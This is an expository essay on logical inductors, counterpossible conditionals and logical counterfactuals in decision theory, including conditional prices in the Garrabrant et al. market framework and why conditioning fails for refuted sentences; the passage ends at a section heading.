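# Logical inductors and the problem of logical counterfactuals

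## What logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals are

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a mathematical language and revises these probabilities day by day as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, defined the notion in *Logical Induction* (2016) and proved that such procedures exist. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a given mathematical or logical sentence were true, when the sentence is in fact false or nobody has settled it. The two are connected because a reasoner who can be unsure about mathematics should presumably be able to say what would follow if an open question were settled either way. It is much less clear whether the reasoner can still do this after the question is settled, and decision theory,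 the study of how an agent should choose between actions, needs an answer.

### Proof, refutation and independence

Mathematicians make the idea of proof exact by fixing a formal theory, which consists of a language with grammatical rules, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A proof of a sentence is a finite list of sentences ending with that sentence, where each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A refutation of a sentence is a proof of its negation. A theory is consistent if no sentence has both a proof and a refutation.

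Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof in a given theory, and logicians call them independent of that theory. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent theory has such sentences if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. If the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) are true, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then the claim that PA is consistent, coded as a statement about numbers, is independent of PA.

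An independent sentence is easily confused with one that is merely open. A program can print the theorems of PA one after another, and every provable sentence will eventually appear. But nobody can compute in advance how long that will take, so as long as neither a sentence nor its negation has appeared, there is no general way to tell whether either ever will. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had been open for 274 years when Garrabrant and colleagues used it as an example.

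### Uncertainty that thinking alone can remove

An observer can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unsure what it will output. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the program's input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which she cannot resolve by thinking; she has to look at the coin. In the second, she knows the input and knows that the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, but she has not worked out the digit. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that follows from what she already knows but that she has not yet derived.

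Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising beliefs in light of observations. It works well for the coin but is useless for the digit, because the ordinary laws of probability do not allow anyone to be unsure of the digit. Suppose claim A implies claim B. Then B holds in every case where A holds, and perhaps in others, so Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A), which is at least Pr(A). Now let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is a 7, then B is a theorem. Any claim implies a theorem, so A implies B, and the reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to the negation of B, so the reasoner must give B probability zero. A sensible person without a computer would give B a probability of about 10%, which violates the laws of probability in both cases.

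Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, because the ideal reasoner of probability theory already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. It also affects the best-known argument for the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that a person whose probabilities violate these laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookie can do the same to anyone who lacks a logical fact that the bookie has, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bookie. Suppose the reasoner is willing to buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit buys the ticket if it is a 7, sells it if it is not, and is certain to profit.

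Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, among others, proposed requiring Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once somebody has proved that A implies B. This allows for ignorance of unproved implications, but it gives no guidance to a mathematician who suspects a connection between two conjectures and cannot prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues instead weaken the Dutch book test. They treat probabilities as market prices and require only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Probabilities that pass this test become consistent in the limit, but on any given day they may still give a 10% chance to a particular value of a digit that nobody has computed.

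### Fermat's last theorem, before and after

Fermat's last theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that any counterexample would yield an elliptic curve that is not modular. (An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and a modular one has a partner among highly symmetric functions called modular forms.) So in 1993 a number theorist could say definitely that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve that is not modular.

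In 1994 Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's last theorem, and on a strict view the answer changed. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, a rule called the principle of explosion. Suppose that P is both true and false, and pick any sentence Q. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Once Fermat's last theorem has been proved, assuming it is false produces a contradiction, from which it follows that 1 = 2 and that √2 is a ratio of whole numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues, who gave this example, find the 1993 answer more reasonable, and it is hard to disagree.

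It is harder to say what made the number theorist's answer reasonable. The falsity of the theorem already implied that 1 = 2 in 1993, though nobody could show it, so she cannot have been reporting everything that follows from the supposition. She was picking out consequences that can be derived through the subject matter, without going through a contradiction. Her answer was also useful, since Wiles's proof works by showing that the curves in question are in fact modular. Mathematicians often refute claims this way, by supposing them true and working out the consequences.

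Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that various writers have wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Their procedure provably has the first twelve. They claim very little about desideratum 16, which is that when questions concern "contradictory states of affairs, a good reasoner should give reasonable answers". Part of the difficulty is that the desideratum includes no test of which answers are reasonable. No one will ever observe a world in which Fermat's last theorem fails, so answers about such a world can't be checked the way a weather forecast can.

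### Whether all counterpossibles are true

Philosophers have argued for decades over what could make an answer to such a question right or wrong. They call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part (its antecedent) a counterpossible. In the survey *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek calls the two main camps vacuists and nonvacuists. Vacuists hold that every counterpossible is true, whatever its "then" part (its consequent), while nonvacuists hold that some are false.

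Vacuism follows from the standard account of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. On that account, "if it had not snowed, the train would have been on time" is true when the train is on time in all the closest possible worlds without snow, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. If the antecedent is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there is none in which the consequent fails, and the counterfactual is true. In the same sense, every golden mountain is a valley, because no golden mountain exists to be an exception. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson defends this result and accepts what it means for Fermat's last theorem: it is true that if the theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. Critics object that Wiles could then have proved the theorem simply by stating that sentence and concluding that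 the theorem holds. Williamson answers that a true sentence can be used in a proof only if it is an axiom, has already been proved, or follows clearly from earlier steps, and that this one meets none of these conditions until someone has proved the theorem by other means.

Lewis also gave a direct argument, which Williamson spells out, for the case where the antecedent is an outright contradiction. In this argument, A □→ C means "if A were true, C would be true", and A is self-contradictory.

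1. By explosion, A logically implies C, for any C whatever.
2. A □→ A holds, since if A were true, A would be true.
3. Counterfactual suppositions are closed under deduction: if A □→ B holds and B logically implies C, then A □→ C holds.
4. With A in the place of B, it follows that A □→ C.

A nonvacuist who extends the view to contradictions has to reject a step, and the usual choice is the third.

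People accept that drawback mostly because of examples. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, that is, constructed a square equal in area to a given circle with compass and straightedge alone, which is impossible. Daniel Nolan asked in 1997 whether sick children in the mountains of South America in Hobbes's time would have cared if he had squared the circle in secret. The claim that they would have cared seems plainly false. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, accommodate this verdict by extending the standard account to include impossible worlds, in some of which Hobbes squares the circle and the children still don't care.

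Williamson replies that the verdict is a by-product of people's good habit of judging a counterfactual by imagining the antecedent and asking whether the consequent would then hold. Once they accept that the children would not have cared, they reject the claim that the children would have cared. That is right when the antecedent is possible, but when it is impossible, on his view, both claims are true and the habit misleads, much as it does with golden mountains. The explanation is plausible as psychology, but Kocurek notes that it does not account for the many philosophers who know that the antecedent is impossible, have no trouble with golden mountains, and still judge the counterpossible false.

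It is also hard to say which impossible worlds are close to the actual one, a difficulty that matters more for anyone who hopes to compute an answer. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, who had argued in 2007 that counterpossibles are not trivial, proposed a measure of closeness in 2013. They count the sentences in each world that formally conflict with the relevant background facts, and break ties by how many of the speaker's relevant a priori inferences the world preserves. Williamson doubts that counting can help when both worlds being compared contain infinitely many sentences. The difficulty is especially clear in arithmetic, because its truths are so closely connected. Suppose a pupil answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. If 5 + 7 had been 13, it seems the pupil would still have been wrong. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so a pupil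 with no right answers would have one. Nonvacuists reply that the laws of arithmetic would have been different under such a supposition, so the chain need not go through. But the chain has to break at some step, and arithmetic offers no reason to choose one step over another.

The best argument for vacuism, to my mind as to Williamson's, comes from proof by contradiction.

To show that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest. Then p! + 1 (where p! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p) would leave remainder 1 on division by every prime, so it would be prime. It would also be larger than the largest prime, so it would be composite. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would therefore be both prime and composite, which is absurd, so no such p exists. Every step is a counterpossible, and a good theory should make them all true. Yet nonvacuists introduce impossible worlds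 precisely so that a hidden absurdity need not lead to an explicit one.

Berto and his co-authors answer, as Kocurek reports, that people doing a proof hold the mathematical facts fixed and may therefore use them under the supposition, while people talking about Hobbes and the children hold other things fixed. Williamson finds this too convenient. He argues that if context could stop people from holding arithmetic fixed, a sentence as strange as "p! + 1 would be both prime and composite" should do so, yet the proof still convinces everyone. Vacuists also need to explain how a mathematician conveys anything by choosing one of these sentences over another if all of them are trivially true.

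Matthias Jenny's 2018 argument for nonvacuism rests on established mathematics rather than intuitions about English. A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is undecidable, and so is the problem of telling whether a formula of first-order logic is valid. But validity is decidable relative to halting, because a formula is valid exactly when a program that searches for a proof of it, and stops on finding one, eventually stops. Other problems, such as telling which sentences of arithmetic are true, remain undecidable even given every answer to the halting problem. Jenny takes these results to be counterfactuals: if the halting problem were decidable, validity would be decidable too, but arithmetical truth still would not be. Since no algorithm could have solved the halting problem, the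 antecedent is impossible, so vacuism would make it equally true that arithmetical truth would be decidable.

One can reply that the counterfactual wording is only a teaching aid. Textbooks define relative decidability with an oracle machine, an algorithm that may look up answers in a supplied list, and that definition supposes nothing impossible. Jenny maintains that the theorists are really after the counterfactual notion, but the teaching-aid reply seems strong enough that the example does not settle the dispute about English. The example is still encouraging for logical counterfactuals, because the theorists obtained exact answers by stating what they add to ordinary computation and what they leave unchanged.

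A reasoner could satisfy Desideratum 16 whichever camp is right. Williamson insists that a vacuously true sentence can still be informative, so he too can prefer the number theorist who mentioned elliptic curves in 1993 to one who said at random that 2 + 2 would be 5. Kocurek also describes an intermediate position, due to Barbara Vetter, on which counterpossibles are trivial when they concern how things would be and nontrivial when they concern what someone's evidence supports. A detective who has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith may say "if it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith" and be right about her evidence, even though Smith was abroad and could not have done it. The 1993 answer fits this evidential reading easily, but questions about what to do fit it much less well.

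### Programs that compare their own outputs

Kocurek repeats David Vander Laan's example of a student who writes a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that if this program were to print the word, PA would be consistent sounds false. Faulty hardware might print anything, but a listener sets that aside and imagines the program running properly with a different output from its actual one.

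An agent that is itself a program has to imagine the same thing about itself. The obvious way to make a good decision is to list the available actions, work out what would happen if the agent took each one, and take the one with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this requires a deterministic agent, one whose code and input fix its action, to reason from false mathematical claims about its own computation. The agent will return exactly one action, so the claim that it returns any other is false, but it must still work out what would happen if that claim were true. Vacuism doesn't help, because "if I returned Low, I would be rich" and "if I returned Low, I would be ruined" would both be true for an agent that does not return Low.

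Conditional probability does not solve this problem. The agent could estimate how well things are likely to go given that it takes an action, but an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent gives every untaken action probability zero, which leaves the estimate undefined. Adding a little randomness makes the estimate defined but does not make it right. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that nearly always takes a poor action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays hit its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks worse than it is. The conditional probabilities are accurate, but they reflect damage that the action did not cause.

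Under causal decision theory, the main rival, an agent imagines changing its physical action and holds fixed everything that the action does not cause. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives nothing. If the other program cooperates with probability p, an agent following causal decision theory expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Many decision theorists defend that choice. Soares and Fallenstein object that the comparison includes outcomes in which two copies of one program return different results. They would have the agent imagine a change in the algorithm's output, which is a logical counterfactual in the strict sense. Both players' actions then change together, so the agent compares 2 for cooperation with 1 for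 defection and cooperates.

They also show that the simplest attempt to define one fails because of explosion. In this attempt, a procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each, it searches PA for a proof that the outcome would result if the agent's program returned some policy, and it recommends the first policy for which it finds such a proof. If the program always returns Low in a game that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low, PA proves that the program does not return Medium. PA therefore also proves that if the program returned Medium, the payoff would be 3, so the procedure may recommend Medium.

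The same procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If PA proved that the procedure would not return some policy, then by explosion PA would also prove that returning that policy leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then return the policy, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a trick of self-reference that leaves the underlying question unanswered. Agents of other designs do run into a similar difficulty, the 5-and-10 problem, in which a false belief about the better of two options keeps the agent from taking it. Soares and Fallenstein allow that logical counterfactuals may have no satisfactory theory, but they thought a good account of logical uncertainty might help explain them. They had no such account in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one in 2016, and named better decision algorithms as a reason to improve its answers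 to counterpossible questions.

### Independent, unsettled and refuted conditions

The natural way to ask a probabilistic reasoner a counterfactual question is to ask for a conditional probability. The probability of A given B is Pr(A and B) divided by Pr(B). Williamson argues that this fails when B is a contradiction, because Pr(B) is then zero and the division is undefined. Treating conditional probability as basic, rather than defining it by division, doesn't help. B implies both A and its negation, so each should have probability 1 given B, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

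His argument assumes the laws of probability, which require logical omniscience. A reasoner who has not yet discovered that B is contradictory may give it a probability well above zero, and the ratio is then defined. How much to trust that ratio depends on how B relates to the theory and to the proofs found so far.

B may be independent of the theory, as the consistency of PA is independent of PA. In that case, no one will ever find a refutation of B. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for such a sentence does not go to zero even in the limit, so conditioning on B never requires dividing by zero.

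The condition B may be unsettled, meaning that the theory can prove or refute it but nobody has yet found the proof or refutation. The falsity of Fermat's last theorem was unsettled in this sense in 1993. The reasoner cannot in general tell whether a condition is unsettled or independent of the theory, so its conditional probabilities have to work in both cases.

B may instead be refuted, as the claim that Fermat's last theorem is false has been since 1994. The inductor's probability for B then tends to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that its probabilities conditional on B are reasonable. When a deterministic agent rejects an action, the statement that it takes that action eventually falls into this category. The statement is not independent, because running the agent's program to its end determines what it returns. It is unsettled while the agent deliberates and refuted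 once somebody has traced the computation through.

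## Conditioning on claims that have not been refuted

Suppose that helper and prg are two slow computer programs, each of which takes a whole number as input and returns another. Helper returns 17 on 10% of inputs. On those inputs prg returns 2 in 90% of cases, and on all other inputs it returns 2 in 10% of cases. Nobody has yet run either program on the number one million. If helper returns 17 on that input, how likely is prg to return 2? The natural answer is 90%, and it seems natural even if helper will in fact return something else. A logical inductor gives the same answer, for reasons that can be stated exactly. (The pair of programs comes from Garrabrant and colleagues; the percentages do not.)

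The inductor's probabilities are prices in a market where one share of a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders are programs that bet in this market. Their bets vary continuously with the prices, and each trader's running time for day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. A deductive process publishes proved sentences day by day. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that propositional logic cannot rule out from the sentences published so far. No trader can exploit the market, which would mean making unlimited profits at limited risk, with both measured across the plausible worlds.

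For a given input n, let A be "prg(n) = 2" and let B be "helper(n) = 17". Assume the programs are too slow for anyone to know their outputs on input n by day n. Assume also the outputs are so irregular that no efficient rule, even one that consults the market prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of inputs on which the frequencies differ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of B on day n then tends to 0.10 and the price of "A and B" tends to 0.09.

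They define the conditional probability of A given B on day n, written P_n(A | B), as follows:

- P_n(A and B) / P_n(B), if P_n(A and B) is less than P_n(B);
- 1 otherwise.

The second line is needed because an inductor may for a while price "A and B" above B, even though "A and B" can't be likelier than B. If it priced "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01 on day 17, dividing the first price by the second would give a probability of 1,200%. In the helper example, the first line applies and gives 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

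That figure is the same for every late input, including the nine in ten on which helper will turn out not to return 17. B is false on those inputs, and anyone can prove it by running helper to the end, but the inductor has a usable answer until someone does.

### The bet behind a conditional price

A trader who disagrees with the figure of 0.9 can bet against it without taking a view on B, using a conditional contract that buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.9 shares of B. The purchase costs 9 cents and the sale brings in 0.9 × 10 = 9 cents, so the contract is free. Its payoff depends on what the two programs return.

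| What turns out to be true | Share of "A and B" | 0.9 shares of B, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| helper returns 17, prg returns 2 | +$1.00 | −$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| helper returns 17, prg returns something else | $0 | −$0.90 | −$0.90 |
| helper does not return 17 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

This is the same as paying 90 cents for a share of A, with a full refund if B is false. If prg returns 2 on 90% of the inputs where helper returns 17, the contract breaks even on those inputs, since 0.9 × 10 cents equals 0.1 × 90 cents.

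Garrabrant and colleagues use these contracts to prove their main result about conditioning. A logical inductor is over a theory if its deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict that theory. Replacing each day's prices in such an inductor with the prices conditional on a sentence B gives another logical inductor, over the theory with B added as an axiom. The same holds for an infinite list of new axioms, if an efficient program can write out the list and the market conditions on the first n axioms on day n.

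The proof supposes that some trader exploits the conditional prices and builds a second trader to exploit the original ones. Whenever the first would buy a share of A at the conditional price, the second buys the conditional contract. The second trader gains and loses what the first does in worlds where B is true, and neither gains nor loses in worlds where B is false. So if the first could make unlimited profits at limited risk, the second could too, which contradicts the assumption that the original market is a logical inductor.

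The construction needs two repairs, one of which concerns division. The contract's terms include the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. This ratio can change abruptly when the price of B is close to zero, but traders have to be continuous. The second trader therefore divides by the price of B or by some small positive number ε, whichever is larger. This changes nothing while the price of B stays above ε. If B is consistent with the theory, there is an ε that the price of B stays above on all but finitely many days. The exceptions don't matter, because a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days.

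The other repair concerns the cap at 1. When the cap applies, the first trader pays a dollar for a share of A, but the second would have to pay more than a dollar for the equivalent contract, so it doesn't buy. It misses no profit, because a share bought for a dollar never pays out more than a dollar.

The theorem implies that every general property of logical inductors also holds for the conditional prices. For instance, if an efficient program lists sentences that the enlarged theory proves, then for large n the nth sentence will have a conditional price close to 1 by day n, even if its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. Conditioning an inductor over no axioms on the axioms of Peano arithmetic also produces an inductor for arithmetic.

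### Supposing an independent sentence

The small number ε in that proof exists because of a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges to a limit, and this limiting price is below 1 if the theory does not prove the sentence and above 0 if the theory does not refute it. The limiting price of an independent sentence is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

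A logical inductor's price for an independent sentence can't converge to zero, because a trader with one dollar could then exploit the market. The trader buys one share for at most 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, so it can never lose more than its dollar. If the price converged to zero, the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Since the sentence is never refuted, there would always be a plausible world in which each share pays a dollar. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so one could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor.

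A companion result, the Occam bounds, quantifies this floor. Let κ be the complexity of the sentence, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For some positive constant C, the same for all sentences, the limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ) if the theory does not refute the sentence, and at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ) if the theory does not prove it. Simple suppositions are therefore guaranteed more weight than complicated ones. A sentence that takes 20 more bits to specify has a floor about a million times lower.

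While the market is still settling, small pricing errors can greatly distort a conditional probability if the condition has a low price. If the price of "A and B" is off by 0.001, the conditional probability is off by 0.01 when the price of B is 0.10, but by 1 when the price of B is 0.001. For an independent condition, this distortion fades over time because the price of B converges to a positive number while the errors shrink. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, so the limiting price of "A and B" divided by that of B is an ordinary conditional probability.

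Some suppositions, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, need infinitely many axioms. A positive lower bound on each axiom's probability would not be enough, because if each had an independent chance of one half, the chance of all of them together would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this does not happen with logical inductors. If a program can list the sentences and they are jointly consistent with the theory, a single positive lower bound holds for the probability that the first n are all true, whatever n is.

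Independent sentences can also stand for observations. Suppose the language has new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that the axioms do not constrain, and each records one bit from a camera. In the limit, the inductor gives any finite string of bits at least a constant multiple of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it. The universal semimeasure is Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor, which assigns weight to every program that might have produced the bits, with more weight on shorter programs. The inductor can therefore learn from experience by conditioning on the bits seen so far, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as empirical induction.

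An independent condition may be false. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", for example, is false if the theorems of arithmetic are true. Conditioning on it still produces a logical inductor over a consistent theory. The conditional price of "some proof in Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction" is close to 1. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the conditional price of "no such proof has f(n) or fewer symbols" is also close to 1 when n is large. Together, these prices amount to a bet that a contradiction exists but that its proof is longer than any length one can name. Logicians explain such situations with structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra, "non-standard" numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. One of these numbers can code the proof.

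This is a false mathematical supposition with orderly consequences, which is what a theory of logical counterfactuals should provide. But the consequences are orderly because the supposition is consistent, so this approach does not help with Fermat's last theorem, whose negation contradicts the axioms, or with an input on which helper returns something other than 17.

### Unsettled conditions and average accuracy

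The theorem about adding axioms doesn't apply to the helper example, where the condition changes with every input and is usually false. Nine in ten of the sentences "helper(1) = 17", "helper(2) = 17" and so on are refutable, so adding them all would be inconsistent. One can still hope for accuracy on average.

The relevant result of Garrabrant and colleagues is called affine recurring unbiasedness. It applies to an infinite sequence of portfolios, one for each day, whose holdings are bounded in size and may depend continuously on the prices. The theory must settle what each portfolio is worth. Each portfolio's error is its price on its day minus its true worth. The running average of these errors comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. The same holds for an average over only the days that an efficient rule selects from the prices, provided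 it selects infinitely many.

To apply this to conditional probabilities, suppose that the inductor keeps assigning a conditional probability of 0.9, while prg returns 2 on only 80% of the inputs where helper returns 17. Each day, we can form a portfolio of one share of "A and B" with 0.8 shares of B sold against it. Its price is 0.09 − 0.8 × 0.10, or one cent. Over a typical hundred inputs, helper returns 17 on ten, and prg returns 2 on eight of those. The shares of "A and B" therefore pay $8, and the sold shares of B cost 0.8 × 10, also $8. The portfolio is worth nothing on average but keeps selling for one cent every day, a lasting bias that the theorem excludes.

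The general argument has the same form. Write q for the conditional price on a given day, and suppose that, over the inputs where B is true, q stays too high on average by at least some fixed amount c. Take one share of "A and B" and sell q − c shares of B. The price of this portfolio is

P(A and B) − (q − c) × P(B) = c × P(B),

because q × P(B) is just P(A and B). The portfolio is worth nothing when B is false. When B is true, it is worth 1 − q + c if A is true and −q + c if A is false, and by assumption these amounts average out to zero or less. So the portfolio is overpriced by at least c × P(B) on average. If the price of B stays above some positive ε, the overpricing is at least c × ε for ever, and the theorem rules it out. A mirror-image argument rules out a conditional price that stays too low.

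The lower bound on the price of B keeps the division continuous, as before, so the theorem allows the portfolio. It also keeps the overpricing from shrinking to zero. If the price of B tended to zero, so would c × P(B), and a conditional price that was wrong by a wide margin might never show up as a bias. In the helper example the price of B tends to 0.10, so any ε below that, such as 0.05, is a valid lower bound on all late days.

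Conditional prices are therefore unbiased over the inputs where B is true, in the sense that their average error there keeps returning to zero, though it may also keep moving away from zero. Suppose prg's outputs came in blocks of ten inputs, then a hundred, then a thousand, with a single unpredictable digit of π deciding all the outputs in each block. Even ideal probabilities would look badly off at the end of most blocks, because each new block outweighs everything before it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error converges to zero when the cases are spread out enough for an efficient program to settle each one before the next comes up. Even then, the result applies to long series and does not establish how soon the prices become good or whether 0.9 is right for input one million.

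This accuracy applies only to inputs on which B is true. When B is false, the outcome doesn't test the conditional price, because the contract pays zero whether that price was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, as the last line of the payoff table shows. The inductor's conditional price is also 0.9 on those inputs only because nobody could tell them apart in advance from the inputs on which B is true.

This link would break if helper returned 17 on 20% of odd inputs and never on even ones. The price of B for even inputs would then go to zero long before anyone ran helper on them, because an efficient program can list those false sentences. A rich trader could hold the conditional price for even inputs at 0.1 without losing money on the mistake, since every contract would be cancelled. The same problem arises when the condition has been refuted, or when it is an action that the agent never takes in a decision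 problem.

### Which facts to hold fixed

Even where the figure of 0.9 is well founded, it measures how strongly "helper returned 17" would count as evidence that prg returned 2. This may differ from the probability needed for a counterfactual. The difference becomes clear when we consider why the two outputs go together.

Suppose helper computes a remote digit of π, at a position that depends on the input, and returns 17 if the digit is 7 and 0 otherwise. One version of prg runs helper and chooses 2 if it gets 17 and 0 otherwise. Another version computes the same digit itself, without running helper, and chooses 2 if the digit is 7 and 0 otherwise. Both versions then compute a second remote digit of π and swap their choice between 2 and 0 if that digit is 0. If digits of π are as patternless as they seem, both versions give the percentages in the example.

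The two versions return the same output on every input, so any bet on their outputs pays the same for both. The conditional probability is 0.9 in both cases.

When the digit is a 4, helper returns 0, and we can ask what prg would have returned if helper had returned 17. In the first version, prg would have received 17 from helper, so the chance of a 2 is 0.9. In the second version, the answer depends on what we hold fixed. If the digit of π stays the same, nothing that prg relies on has changed, so someone who doesn't know the digits should keep the probability she had before the supposition, which is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If we instead assume that helper still reports the digit correctly, the digit would have been a 7, and the chance is again 0.9.

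Conditioning always takes the second course. The sentence "helper returned 17 and the digit is not a 7" is refutable on every input, so its price goes to zero, and supposing that helper returned 17 also means supposing that the digit is a 7. This is right in both versions for someone who has just heard that helper returned 17 and wants to predict prg, but in the second version it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what depends on helper's output, at least if arithmetic is supposed to stay fixed.

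A simpler case shows that more data would not help. A fair coin has landed tails, out of sight, and a player then guesses heads. If she had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But if one instead holds fixed that her guess was wrong, it follows that the coin would have landed heads. The second conclusion is absurd, but the probabilities do not show this, because the guess is statistically independent of how the coin landed and, since the coin is fair, also of whether the guess is right.

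In the thin sense, a counterfactual is any rule for changing one fact and adjusting the others that agrees with the joint probabilities. Both rules for the coin qualify. A thick concept of counterfactuals also specifies which rule is correct. For coins, causal models of the kind Judea Pearl developed can specify this, because a guess made after the toss does not influence the toss. A logical inductor provides joint probabilities for mathematical sentences, but it has no counterpart to the causal model.

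Simplicity depends on vocabulary, so the gap can't be filled just by holding the simpler fact fixed, such as how the coin landed instead of whether the guess was right. In a language with basic words for "guess" and "match", how the coin landed is the compound fact.

Looking at the programs themselves is more promising, since the first version of prg runs helper and the second does not. An inductor also has prices for sentences about source code, so this information is available, but the conditional probability doesn't use it. However, a programmer could paste the whole text of helper into prg under another name. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the outputs of the identical programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma to change together, which suggests that if helper had returned 17, the pasted copy would have too. But the second version of prg also computes the digit that determines helper's output,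 using different code, so a rule would have to specify how different the code can be before it no longer counts as a copy.

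## Conditioning on refuted claims

In their theorem about adding axioms, Garrabrant and colleagues state that the prices conditional on B always form a logical inductor over the theory with B added. This holds even when the theory refutes B, but only because every computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor over an inconsistent theory. So the theorem doesn't help determine what would follow if Fermat's last theorem, proved in 1994, were false.

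### Why every sequence of prices passes

The reason lies in the exact definition of exploitation. For each day n and each world that is plausible on that day, the trader's bets through day n have a net value, which is what they would be worth in that world minus what they cost. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, across all days, is bounded below but not above.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process publishes "1 + 1 = 2" on day 10. Through day 9, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader could lose at most 9 × 50 cents, or $4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's profit after n days is n × 50 cents. This profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

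Now suppose we add a sentence B that the theory refutes, such as "helper(4) = 17" when helper in fact returns 0 on input 4. If the deductive process publishes the negation of B on day 50, the list of accepted sentences contains both B and its negation from that day on. No assignment of true and false satisfies both, so no plausible worlds remain and there are no values to collect after day 49. By then the trader's profit is at most 49 × 50 cents, or $24.50. Because the profit has this upper limit, the trader doesn't exploit the market, even though the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever.

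No other trader can exploit it either. In 49 days a trader bets on finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so its possible profits have a maximum. The same argument works if B is refuted on a day other than day 50. If the theory and B are inconsistent, some finite set of the sentences published by the deductive process rules B out, and the process finishes publishing that set on some day.

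The proof of the theorem in the paper's appendix mentions this case briefly, then assumes consistency. The rest of the proof needs this assumption because the price of a refuted B eventually falls below any ε chosen for the division. Even if the division were safe, the conditional contracts would earn the trader nothing, because they pay only in worlds where B is true, and the refutation rules out those worlds.

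So the theorem holds for refuted conditions much as every counterpossible is true for a vacuist. The other properties of logical inductors do not carry over, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove them only for consistent theories. Some cannot carry over, such as provability induction: if an efficient program lists provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, and if it lists refutable ones, the price tends to 0. An inconsistent theory proves and refutes every sentence, so the conditional prices would have to tend to both 1 and 0.

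Building a new inductor with B among its axioms doesn't avoid the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, but if the process reaches a contradiction, any computable sequence of prices counts as one.

### When the price of B reaches zero

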